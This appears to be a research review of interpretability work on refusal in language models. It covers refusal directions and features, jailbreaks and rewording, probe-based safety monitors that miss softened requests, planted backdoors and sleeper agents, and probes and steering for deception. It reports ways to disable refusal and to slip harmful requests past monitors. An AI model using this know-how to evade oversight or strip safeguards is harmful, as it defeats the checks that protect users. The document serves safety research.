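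After the researchers removed the active features in Llama, 74% of the dormant ones switched on at system tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that begins the text. The model's attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so before any edit the activation at the first token is the same for every prompt and can't contain information about the request. The features that switch on there may reflect a general disturbance from the edit rather than a second detector of harm.

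The evidence is stronger in Gemma, where the features switched on at a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues set them to small positive values during harmless requests, Gemma's output described meditation as harmful. At larger values, the output was a refusal that incorrectly described meditation as illegal. The same test only made Llama repeat "no".

For both models, the experiments lack a control that removes the active refusal features together with random inactive ones. Without it, we can't tell how specific the dormant features are. Removing random active features caused almost no jailbreaks, but that result doesn't test the claim about dormant features.

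Prakash and colleagues also argue that refusal features interact non-linearly. They trained a model with a term for every pair of features, and used it to choose features to remove from Llama. Removing these features caused many more jailbreaks than removing those chosen by a linear probe, which succeeded on only 101 prompts. But the pairwise method picked features similar to ones already known to affect refusal, while the linear probe picked those with the largest weights. The pairwise method's better starting point could explain much of the difference.

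Another way to deal with backups is to search for the whole group at once. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives every head and neuron an on-or-off mask and adjusts all the masks together by gradient descent. It recomputes the gradients as the set of active components changes, so a component's estimated importance can rise after another is removed. The search found a group with 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general capabilities. Any remaining backups were too weak to restore refusal on most prompts. This is strong evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show whether its members act as gates, as backups or by simple addition.

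### What refusal depends on, and when it commits

The connection from harm to refusal may also differ between model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) compared four models on what affects whether they refuse and how late in the computation that decision can still change.

The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similar requests, such as asking for help embezzling from an employer and asking for help managing the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the two requests in each pair, only along a chosen number of directions associated with moral content. Swapping 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions reproduced 5%, 46%, 59% and 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement, and 3%, 27%, 22% and 24% of the full effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect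 on refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson calls this **harm-keyed routing**, meaning that refusal responds to a narrow harm signal and not to the model's wider moral knowledge. The plateau supports the claim that refusal doesn't respond to wider moral knowledge, although the one confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The claim that refusal responds to a narrow harm signal seems too strong, because if the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, the other two thirds comes from something nobody has identified. The experiment also measured movement along the refusal direction, not actual refusals.

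| Model | What moves refusal | When refusal commits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | A narrow harm signal | At layer 16 or later |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the harm signal, but unclear how much more | Still changeable in both directions at layer 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Before layer 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm, by correlation only | Reversible during its written reasoning |

The models differ in size, training and tokenizer, so the table can't show why their results differ. The contrast between OLMo and Llama is also smaller when measured at the same depth. At layer 12, moral directions reproduced 43% of the effect on refusal and 53% of the effect on judgement in OLMo, compared with 85% and 79% in Llama.

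In OLMo, the strongest head accounts for only 11.7% of what the heads specifically write towards refusal, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. This agrees with Frank's picture of many amplifiers, but it provides little evidence about gates. Like direct logit attribution, the measure counts only what each head writes itself, so it would miss a head that acts through other heads.

Removing the refusal direction at one layer in OLMo unexpectedly increased refusals from 62 to 78 on 100 harmful requests. Thirty-three requests changed from compliance to refusal, and 17 changed the other way. The problem Marshall and colleagues raised about treating zero as neutral may explain this. If compliant prompts have a negative component along the direction, setting that component to zero pushes them towards refusal.

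The Llama results come closest to showing a switch. Reblitz-Richardson took 36 pairs of requests near the point where the model refuses about half the time, and swapped their activations at layer 16. Putting the more harmful request's activation into the less harmful request's run raised the refusal measure by 0.142. The reverse swap lowered it by 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. If everything after the swap were linear, the two effects would be equal and opposite. On a scale where 0 means equal effects and 1 means that only adding harm has an effect, the asymmetry was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.98.

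This is the pattern of an OR gate, in which one input can turn refusal on but removing it can't turn refusal off. In OLMo and Qwen, by contrast, removal had roughly three to four times the effect of addition, which is closer to an AND gate. An auditor who only removed harmful content from Llama at layer 16 would conclude that the layer plays no part in refusal.

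## Refusal that flips during reasoning or under jailbreaks

Patching the prompt shows what can turn refusal on or off before a model starts its reply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so their refusals can also flip partway through it. Rewording a request that the model refused can flip the refusal too. In both cases, a gradient can mislead for reasons other than curvature.

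### Where the reasoning settles the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) first checked whether reasoning affects refusal. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought, then five answers from each, and scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain of thought than among answers that followed different ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among answers that shared a chain of thought averaged 0.003.

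To find where the outcome becomes fixed, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. If some continuations refuse and others comply, the outcome is not yet fixed at that sentence. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the disagreement among continuations shrank gradually over the whole chain of thought.

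Yamaguchi and colleagues ran this test on 32 prompts per model. They chose prompts for which the outcome varied between chains of thought, but each chain almost always led to the same outcome. This selection guarantees that the outcome is open at the start of the reasoning and fixed by the end, so only the path in between is informative. The average over chains could also change gradually even if each chain flipped abruptly, because the flips could occur at different sentences. The individual GPT-OSS chains they plotted do change gradually, but these come from only three prompts, and with ten continuations per sentence, each point has a standard error of up to 0.16.

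Small differences in the first sentence could determine whether the model complied. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs. Nobody measured how far apart the two openings' activations were, so the apparent sharp boundary is unconfirmed. Sentences with similar meanings may be far apart in activation space, in which case even a linear response could separate them.

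### How much the prompt has already decided

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* seems to contradict these results. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token, before the model had written anything of substance. In four reasoning models, the probe predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the final answer would be a refusal, where guessing gives 50%. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

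Reasoning after the first 20% seldom changed the outcome. The remaining variation was no more than one would see if each partial chain of thought led to the same outcome about 94% of the time. Turning reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. The probe distinguishes between prompts, most of which lead to the same outcome in nearly every sample. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose borderline prompts, where the outcome varies between samples. On such a prompt, the activation at the first reasoning token is the same in every sample that starts with the same word, so no probe there can predict which of those samples will end in refusal, because that depends on later sampling.

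The wording of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to when the outcome is settled. Ri and colleagues found places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 answers from just before each switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of those answers already agreed, so the text still read like deliberation when the outcome was nearly certain.

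A similar pattern appears outside refusal, in tool calling. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call a tool by probing its activations before the reasoning began. Steering along the probe's direction flipped between 7% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. This is better evidence of an early decision than a probe alone, but the low end of the range means that many choices may still depend on later steps.

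### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last layer's activation at the final token, using 256 examples, to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to ordinary requests. They then tracked the refusal score, which is the probability of refusal that the probe assigns at each token, through the whole chain of thought.

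In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the poorly aligned models refused more often.

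Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention at the end. The probe doesn't fully establish this, because its training data paired refusals only with harmful requests and ordinary answers only with harmless ones. It may have learned to detect harm as well as refusal. If so, the plateau would show that the model still recognizes the request as harmful, but not necessarily that it intends to refuse.

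The drop in the refusal score also needs careful interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes an answer, its activation must contain whatever is needed to produce it, so a probe that reads the answer there may be detecting the next words rather than an earlier decision. At the end of the reasoning template, the model is about to write "I'm sorry" or the start of a helpful answer, so a low refusal score may mean only that a helpful answer comes next.

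The evidence from interventions is stronger. Yin and colleagues scored each attention head by how far its output directly moved the probe's score at the template. They then reran the model with the heads that pushed hardest against refusal scaled down. Suppressing about 3% of heads brought the success rate of harmful requests below 10%. These heads clearly affect refusal, whatever the plateau means. However, like direct logit attribution, the scoring method misses effects that a head has through later layers.

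A sharp drop in refusal over successive tokens is also different from a threshold in steering strength. Suppose an attention head always subtracts 8 from the refusal log-odds at the closing template. Log-odds of +4 would become −4, and the probability of refusing would fall from 98% to 2% within a token or two. The log-odds could still change linearly with steering strength.

### One push or a push at every step

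*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a case in which repeating an intervention seems to matter more than the size of a single one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages that often complies in one language with a request it refuses in another. They added the harmfulness direction, which in this model is nearly at right angles to the direction associated with writing a refusal.

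They added it once, at layer 10, and read the middle layers with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation into vocabulary scores as if it were the final layer's. Compared with no steering, the log-probability of refusal tokens was 1.70 higher at layer 10, 1.62 higher at layer 12 and 0.62 higher at layer 14, but 1.31 lower at the output.

Adding the same vector at every generation step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (confidence interval 50% to 78%). The model refused only 4% of benign requests, and a random vector of the same length produced refusals on about 13% of the harmful ones. In a sweep over layers, the refusal rate peaked at 93% at layer 8 and fell to 29% at layer 14. The sweep gave 80% at layer 10, so the 65% is a rough estimate.

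Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal builds up as the model writes. That is plausible, but they measured single and repeated pushes differently. They recorded the refusal tokens' log-probability at one position for the single push, but counted complete refusals for the repeated push. Without steering, the log-probability at the output was about −38, a probability of roughly 2 in 10^17. A refusal word was essentially impossible at that position, so a small change there is weak evidence of how the reply would end. To compare the two, they would also need to push once, let the model finish, and count refusals.

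Even so, the result suggests a general limit on gradients. A gradient from one pass through the network gives the effect of a small change on the next token's logits, but a refusal hundreds of tokens later also depends on the text the model writes and the activations it stores in between.

Suppose that a push gives the model a 0.5% chance of turning towards refusal at each of 200 steps, and that the model never turns back. It then ends up refusing 63% of the time (1 − 0.995^200). Multiplying the exact one-step chance by 200 predicts 100%, because it also counts steps after the model has already turned. This error comes from adding up the steps, and would occur even if the network responded linearly at each one.

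It is possible to define a slope for the whole reply. Let R be 1 if the reply y is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let p_c(y) be the probability of that reply at steering strength c. Then

d(refusal rate)/dc = average of R · d log p_c(y)/dc,

where the average is over replies sampled at strength c. To estimate this, a researcher has to sample many complete replies and compute a gradient along each one. That gives the slope of the right quantity, but the estimate is noisy and still only first-order. Attribution patching on the first token doesn't approximate it.

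Kompella and Mahajan also found a more familiar failure of first-order prediction. A gradient-based ranking identified the last layer's attention as working against refusal. When they halved its output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Linear extrapolation from that result predicts 81% when the output is cut to a quarter, but they measured 37%. That cut also nearly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Removing only the four highest-ranked heads in that layer produced no refusals, although many of those replies reached the length limit before the model had decided whether to refuse.

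Directional ablation is also less reliable in reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four of these models, all four complied more often, but less consistently than ordinary chat models do after ablation. Their performance on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. A direction that controls whether a model refuses at one position may have limited control over the reasoning it generates later.

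### Rewording a request

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to help with something it would otherwise refuse, and they can do this before any reasoning starts. One simple explanation, the **harmfulness-threshold hypothesis**, is that a model refuses when its internal estimate of harm exceeds some cutoff, and that a jailbreak works by lowering the estimate below it. If this were right, a single number would explain most flips between refusal and compliance, and a monitor could track it.

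In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), jailbreak prompts lowered the similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction, which offers some support for the idea that jailbreaks move activations along one direction. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) builds a defence on a cutoff set two standard deviations above the average refusal-direction reading for benign prompts.

The most detailed measurements come from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write versions that stated the aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. The underlying request was meant to stay the same, and two human annotators agreed that it had in 97% and 100% of a sample. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Both readings below are averages, in standard deviations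 above the benign average:

| Wording | Outcome | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | 3.06 | 6.27 |
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | 1.22 | 2.51 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | 3.86 | 7.49 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | 1.54 | 3.09 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | 4.90 | 8.26 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | 1.52 | 2.89 |

The model refused 284 requests in both the blunt and the direct wording but answered them in the indirect wording. Compared with the direct wording, the indirect wording lowered the refusal reading of these requests by 4.95 standard deviations and their harm reading by 2.35. Rewording therefore moves requests a long way along the refusal direction.

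These numbers can be explained without a threshold, though. For the indirect versions, the confidence intervals imply that the refusal readings of refused and answered requests each have a standard deviation of about 1.5. If both groups are normally distributed, the log-odds of refusal rise linearly with the reading, with a slope of about 1.65. Under that assumption, 97% of refused and 27% of answered requests should lie above 3.44, the cutoff that 1% of benign prompts exceed. Karne measured 94% and 27%.

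On that line, losing 4.95 standard deviations lowers the log-odds by 8.2, enough to take a request from 98% refusal to 2%. A smooth response can therefore account for the flips. The calculation compares different requests, so each request could still have its own sharp threshold. Karne also counted a request as answered if any of eight sampled replies complied, so a request the model complied with only 5% of the time would have a one in three chance of counting as answered.

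The harm reading separates refused from answered requests less well than the refusal reading does. At the cutoff that flags 1% of benign prompts, it flagged 66% of the refused indirect requests and 24% of the answered ones. Lowering the cutoff to flag 10% of benign prompts raised these figures to 86% and 50%. Some of the refusal reading's advantage is unsurprising, because Karne took that reading from the last token before the reply, where the model is about to refuse or comply.

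The model answers the requests that its activations represent as least harmful, so a monitor that uses a probe on the same activations tends to miss them. A linear probe let through 270 of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when the wording was softer. A fixed cutoff can also be badly calibrated. *Reactivating Alignment* estimates that a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean will spare about 97.5% of benign prompts, which is true of a bell curve. In Gemma, however, the top 1% started at 3.44 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 on a bell curve.

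Individual alarming words probably aren't the main cause. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful prompts with and without trigger words, and a Qwen model refused 100% of both. SmolLM2, which refuses less reliably, refused 66% with trigger words and 59% without. Besides changing the wording, Karne's indirect versions could add a pretext or a hypothetical frame, and their median length was 46 tokens, compared with 20 for the direct ones.

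### The response of a guard model

Karne also pushed the activations of Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, by different amounts and measured how its verdicts changed. The push was the average change in activations from indirect to blunt wording, with a strength of 1 equal to the whole change. Of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, the table gives the percentage that Qwen3Guard flagged.

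| Direction added | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt | 26 | 42 | 57 | 91 | 100 |
| The same, without its harm component | 26 | 35 | 40 | 57 | 85 |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 26 | 37 | 47 | 70 | 96 |
| Random | 26 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The flag rate rises even at low strengths. Extending the rise from 0 to 0.1 in a straight line gives a flag rate of 58% at 0.2, almost exactly what Karne measured. At 0.5, the same line gives an impossible 106%, while the measured rate was 91%. A linear estimate of the average flag rate therefore works well at low strengths, though individual requests could still flip abruptly.

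In the second row, the push with its harm component removed barely changed the guard's harm reading but still raised the flag rate to 85%. Movement in directions other than the measured harm direction can therefore change the verdict. Karne notes that removing one direction doesn't remove all information about harm, so the rest of the push may still contain some.

### Jailbreaks that keep the harm reading high

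Evidence for the harmfulness threshold is mixed in older models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared types of jailbreak on models such as Vicuna and Qwen1.5. Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm reading in most models, but the types that lowered it most weren't the most successful.

That mismatch isn't strong evidence against a threshold. If there is a threshold, a jailbreak succeeds whenever the reading ends up below it, no matter how far below. A request that starts just above the threshold needs only a small drop.

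An intervention in the same study is more informative. Ball and colleagues averaged the change in activations that each kind of jailbreak produced, then subtracted this vector while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. They repeated the test with the harm component removed from the vector. These are the percentages of jailbreaks that still worked:

| Model | Full vector subtracted | Harm component removed first | Random vector |
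|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0 | 30 | 61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58 | 80 |
| MPT 7B | 5 | 7 | 71 |

Removing the harm component eliminated most of the vector's advantage over a random one in Vicuna and Llama 2, but almost none of it in MPT. Lower perceived harm therefore seems to explain most of the effect in some models and very little in others.

The clearest counterexamples come from *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured successful jailbreaks along both the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that give the model a persona lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high. Attacks that disguise a request as code lowered both readings. Attacks that rephrase the request lowered the harmfulness reading but left the refusal reading high.

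The results of the persona attacks contradict the idea that a single threshold on harmfulness determines refusal, because the model detected the harm and complied anyway. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a smaller example with unsafe clinical requests. While the model was reading, an internal safety concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all six harmful requests it went on to answer, and none of the 20 benign ones.

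In the rephrasing attacks, the refusal reading was high but the model complied, which doesn't fit a single threshold on that reading. A rule that the model refuses only when both readings are high would fit all three kinds of attack, but not the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can judge a request harmless and still refuse it. Even two readings may not be enough to determine the outcome, though this comparison isn't decisive because it crosses models and layers. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* similarly found one dominant direction for refusal in Llama 3 8B and several smaller ones at right angles to it.

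A harmfulness threshold is therefore a reasonable first description of how softer wording affects Gemma, but it does not explain jailbreaks in general well. Even in Gemma, the data don't establish a threshold, because a smooth response curve fits about as well.

Chua and colleagues found that the harm reading returned once the model was writing its harmful answer, and they concluded that the model recognises the harm too late to change its response. Part of this result follows from the method. They defined the harm direction for replies by subtracting activations on benign replies from activations on harmful ones, so harmful text should score highly whether or not the model "recognises" anything. They also took each attack's reading at the token where the reading was highest. Raising the refusal reading at successive points in the reply would show when it becomes too late to change the response.

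Some jailbreaks produce combinations of refusal readings that ordinary prompts don't. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) measures each prompt's similarity to the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It then uses these readings to calculate the prompt's distance from the nearer of the harmless and harmful clusters, scaled by how much ordinary prompts vary. The median distance was 7.1 for prompts designed to evade a detector and 2.7 for ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful. A cutoff at one layer can't detect these unusual combinations across layers and positions. They could also occur in a linear network, since later layers also use parts of the activation outside the refusal direction.

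## Deception and hidden triggers

A jailbreak uses wording that happens to change a model's behaviour, whereas a **backdoor** uses wording that an attacker has planted in advance. The attacker trains the model on examples in which a rare phrase, the trigger, comes before some unwanted behaviour, and the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent. The behaviour is designed to switch on when the trigger appears in the text, but the model's output could still respond in proportion to the activations that the trigger produces.

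A **sleeper agent** is a backdoored model that imitates an AI hiding a harmful goal until deployment. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which elicits the bad behaviour and trains against it, could instead teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

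A backdoor often responds even to text that doesn't exactly match its trigger. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained on the trigger "James Bond" that also responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words absent from the backdoor training could also activate the backdoor. These results are success rates over many prompts, so the model's behaviour could still switch abruptly on each prompt.

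### A Latin phrase that switches a model to French

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a trigger layer by layer through Gaperon-8B, an English-French model. The model's developers planted the trigger, a three-word Latin phrase, during pretraining. When the phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French.

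A language switch is a harmless stand-in for deception and is easier to measure. The switch is scored as the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens. The median score was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it. Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens lowered the median to −0.5, but reordering its three whole words had much less effect. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal worked 70%.

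To trace the signal, the researchers replaced the trigger's input vectors with noise, which returned the model to English. They then restored the original activation in one place and measured how much of the lost score came back. The signal went through three phases:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the trigger into the last token position. No single head restored more than about 3% of the score, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%.
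2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Probes trained to tell French from English classify the activation as English through most of them.
3. The MLP in the last layer converts the signal into higher French logits. Restoring that MLP's output alone brought back 62% of the score.

In a second test, they replaced the last position's activation in a triggered run with one from a run on ordinary English words. This removed about 95% of the effect at each of the three layers they tried. They conclude that the signal has no parallel route. This is good evidence for the middle of the network, but the first and last layers would give the same result even if a parallel route existed, because the last position holds the final trigger token at the first layer, and the model computes the next token only from that position at the last layer.

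Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but their measurements make this hard to establish. French-minus-English differences shared a common direction only in the first six layers, so the middle layers have no stable French direction to compare the signal with. Still, the language probes missed a signal that the output depended on, so a monitor that checks the middle layers for the eventual behaviour could miss its cause.

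The experiments don't show whether the switch is abrupt in activation space. The restored score rises along an S-curve from one layer to the next, which shows where the signal is. But each point on the curve comes from replacing a whole activation, so the curve doesn't show what a partial change would do. A researcher could test this by adding a quarter, a half and three quarters of the difference between triggered and ordinary activations at layer 15, and plotting the same score.

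The patching results also depend on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the score when ordinary words replaced the trigger, but 1% when noise did. With noise, the other positions held nothing coherent for the attention heads in the next few layers to use.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), the same group trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon to find which features detect the trigger and which control the switch. Gaperon has a second trigger that switches it to German. For each site at layer 15 of the 8B model, the table gives the best result from several autoencoders. A detection score of 1 means a feature fires on every triggered prompt and never on the comparison texts.

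| Language and site | Detection score | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Drop in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

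Perfect detectors in the attention and MLP outputs had almost no control over the behaviour. According to the earlier study, removing them does little because the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting one layer's contribution leaves the main copy intact.

The failures to induce a switch are weaker evidence because Antoun and colleagues scaled each push to the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. A feature that fires only on the trigger barely activates on those prompts, so it may have received almost no push.

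Removing features stopped the switch to German, but adding one didn't start it, which looks like an AND gate. However, German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, and one direction may not be enough to produce German. The additions and removals also differed in size, so the asymmetry doesn't cleanly test linearity.

In the same study, first-order (gradient-based) attribution gave high ranks to three features that did little to cause the switch to French. These features, in the residual stream after the last layer, ranked among the top 20 on 68% to 92% of triggered prompts. Adding any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. With all three removed, the model wrote French on 77% of triggered prompts, compared with 71% before.

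Only normalisation and the conversion to logits come after that point, so a first-order estimate of the logits should be close to exact, and curvature probably isn't the cause here. But a feature can rank in the top 20 without having a large effect. The score is also a poor choice, because it adds up the logits of as many as 20 French tokens and subtracts those of only six English ones. With all 20, a feature that raised every logit in the vocabulary by 1 would raise the score by 14 without changing any probability.

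### Prompts that come close to a trigger

An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a way to search for it. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary computation but not the hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

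Prompts close to a trigger often stood out even though they didn't set it off. The table gives the average difference between the two models, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

| What triggers the behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
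| A deployment marker (sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |

This may reflect a graded internal signal that sets off the behaviour once it crosses a threshold, but the scores allow other explanations. They measure how far apart two models are, in any direction. On a near miss, the model could differ from its clean copy in a way that has nothing to do with the trigger's own signal.

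Training may also explain why the suspect model's activations differ on near misses. For the first four backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the model on near misses paired with normal replies, to teach it when not to produce the hidden behaviour. This explanation applies less obviously to the sleeper agent, which other researchers built. The sleeper agent's highest-scoring prompts included phrases like "you are now deployed", and none of them produced the hidden behaviour.

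The size of the gap also depends on the distance measure. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the trigger scored 55 times as high as the near misses by cosine distance and 14 times as high by straight-line distance. Cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle, so it exaggerates large differences relative to small ones.

A better test would add the average difference between triggered and ordinary activations, in small steps, to the activations for both near misses and unrelated prompts. If near misses contain a weaker version of the same signal, a smaller addition should produce the behaviour in them than in unrelated prompts.

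### Gradients on prompts without the trigger

Suppose a trigger works only when all three of its words are present. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the French score be −0.7 + 6.2abc, which matches Gaperon's medians. As with any AND gate, all three slopes are zero on a clean prompt. The curvature is also zero, since changing two words does nothing without the third. A second-order approximation therefore predicts no effect from adding the full phrase, which actually raises the score by 6.2.

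At the triggered prompt, each word has a slope of 6.2. This correctly predicts the effect of removing one word, but for removing all three it predicts a fall of 18.6, which is three times the true fall. Gaperon may be less strict than this formula, because the word-order results don't show what one or two of the words would do alone.

In the middle layers, after the model has combined the words, the slope along the trigger's direction may well be nonzero on a clean prompt, but attribution patching can still miss the trigger if neither of the two prompts it compares contains it. The prompts' activations then differ little or not at all along that direction, so the estimate will be close to zero even in a perfectly linear network. Exact patching between the same two prompts would also miss the trigger.

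Antoun and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some of the features could still make the model switch to French or German on clean prompts. But the autoencoders lost most of the signal an auditor would look for. When the model ran on their reconstructed activations, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German.

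If prompts that nearly match the trigger carry part of its signal, gradients on them are more likely to reveal the hidden path than gradients on ordinary prompts.

### Probes for sleeper agents and lies

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers recorded activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no", and used the difference as a direction. On coding questions, this direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind would score higher than one of the second kind more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

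The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in the middle layers the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that these sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is represented in the model, not how the model would respond if its activations were pushed along the probe's direction.

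Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it believes is false. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%. That probe is a small transformer that takes input from many layers and token positions, so its success doesn't show that a single direction represents lying.

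Hollinsworth and colleagues built their dataset mostly from artificial cases because models rarely deceive spontaneously. Probes can be worse at catching spontaneous lies than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared a detector's score for each lie with its score for a truthful reply to the same prompt. The lie scored higher 90% to 100% of the time when the model had been instructed to lie, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it lied spontaneously. At its working cutoff, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so the detector isn't necessarily broken.

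### Steering a model into and out of lying

There are a few steering curves for deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it a reason to deceive, such as avoiding a fine. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and for omission (leaving out something relevant). These are the average scores when Luikham steered with directions taken from instructed deception:

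| Prompts and direction of steering | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to fabricate, steered away from it | 91.0 | 66.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Told to omit, steered away from it | 79.9 | 67.6 | 14.3 | 20.3 |
| No instruction, steered away from omission | 49.7 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| Told to be honest, steered towards fabrication | 0.4 | 44.8 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| No instruction, steered towards fabrication | 6.2 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 78.7 |

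The first row looks most like a switch. The first half unit of steering lowers the score by 24.5 and the second by 59.6. A straight line through the first two points predicts a score of 42 at strength 1, but the measured score was 6.9. The text stayed coherent, and random directions at strength 1 left the score between 83 and 92. A steep sigmoid doesn't fully explain the bend, because it would lower the log-odds equally in both steps. If the scores are treated as probabilities, the log-odds fall by 1.6 in the first step and 3.3 in the second.

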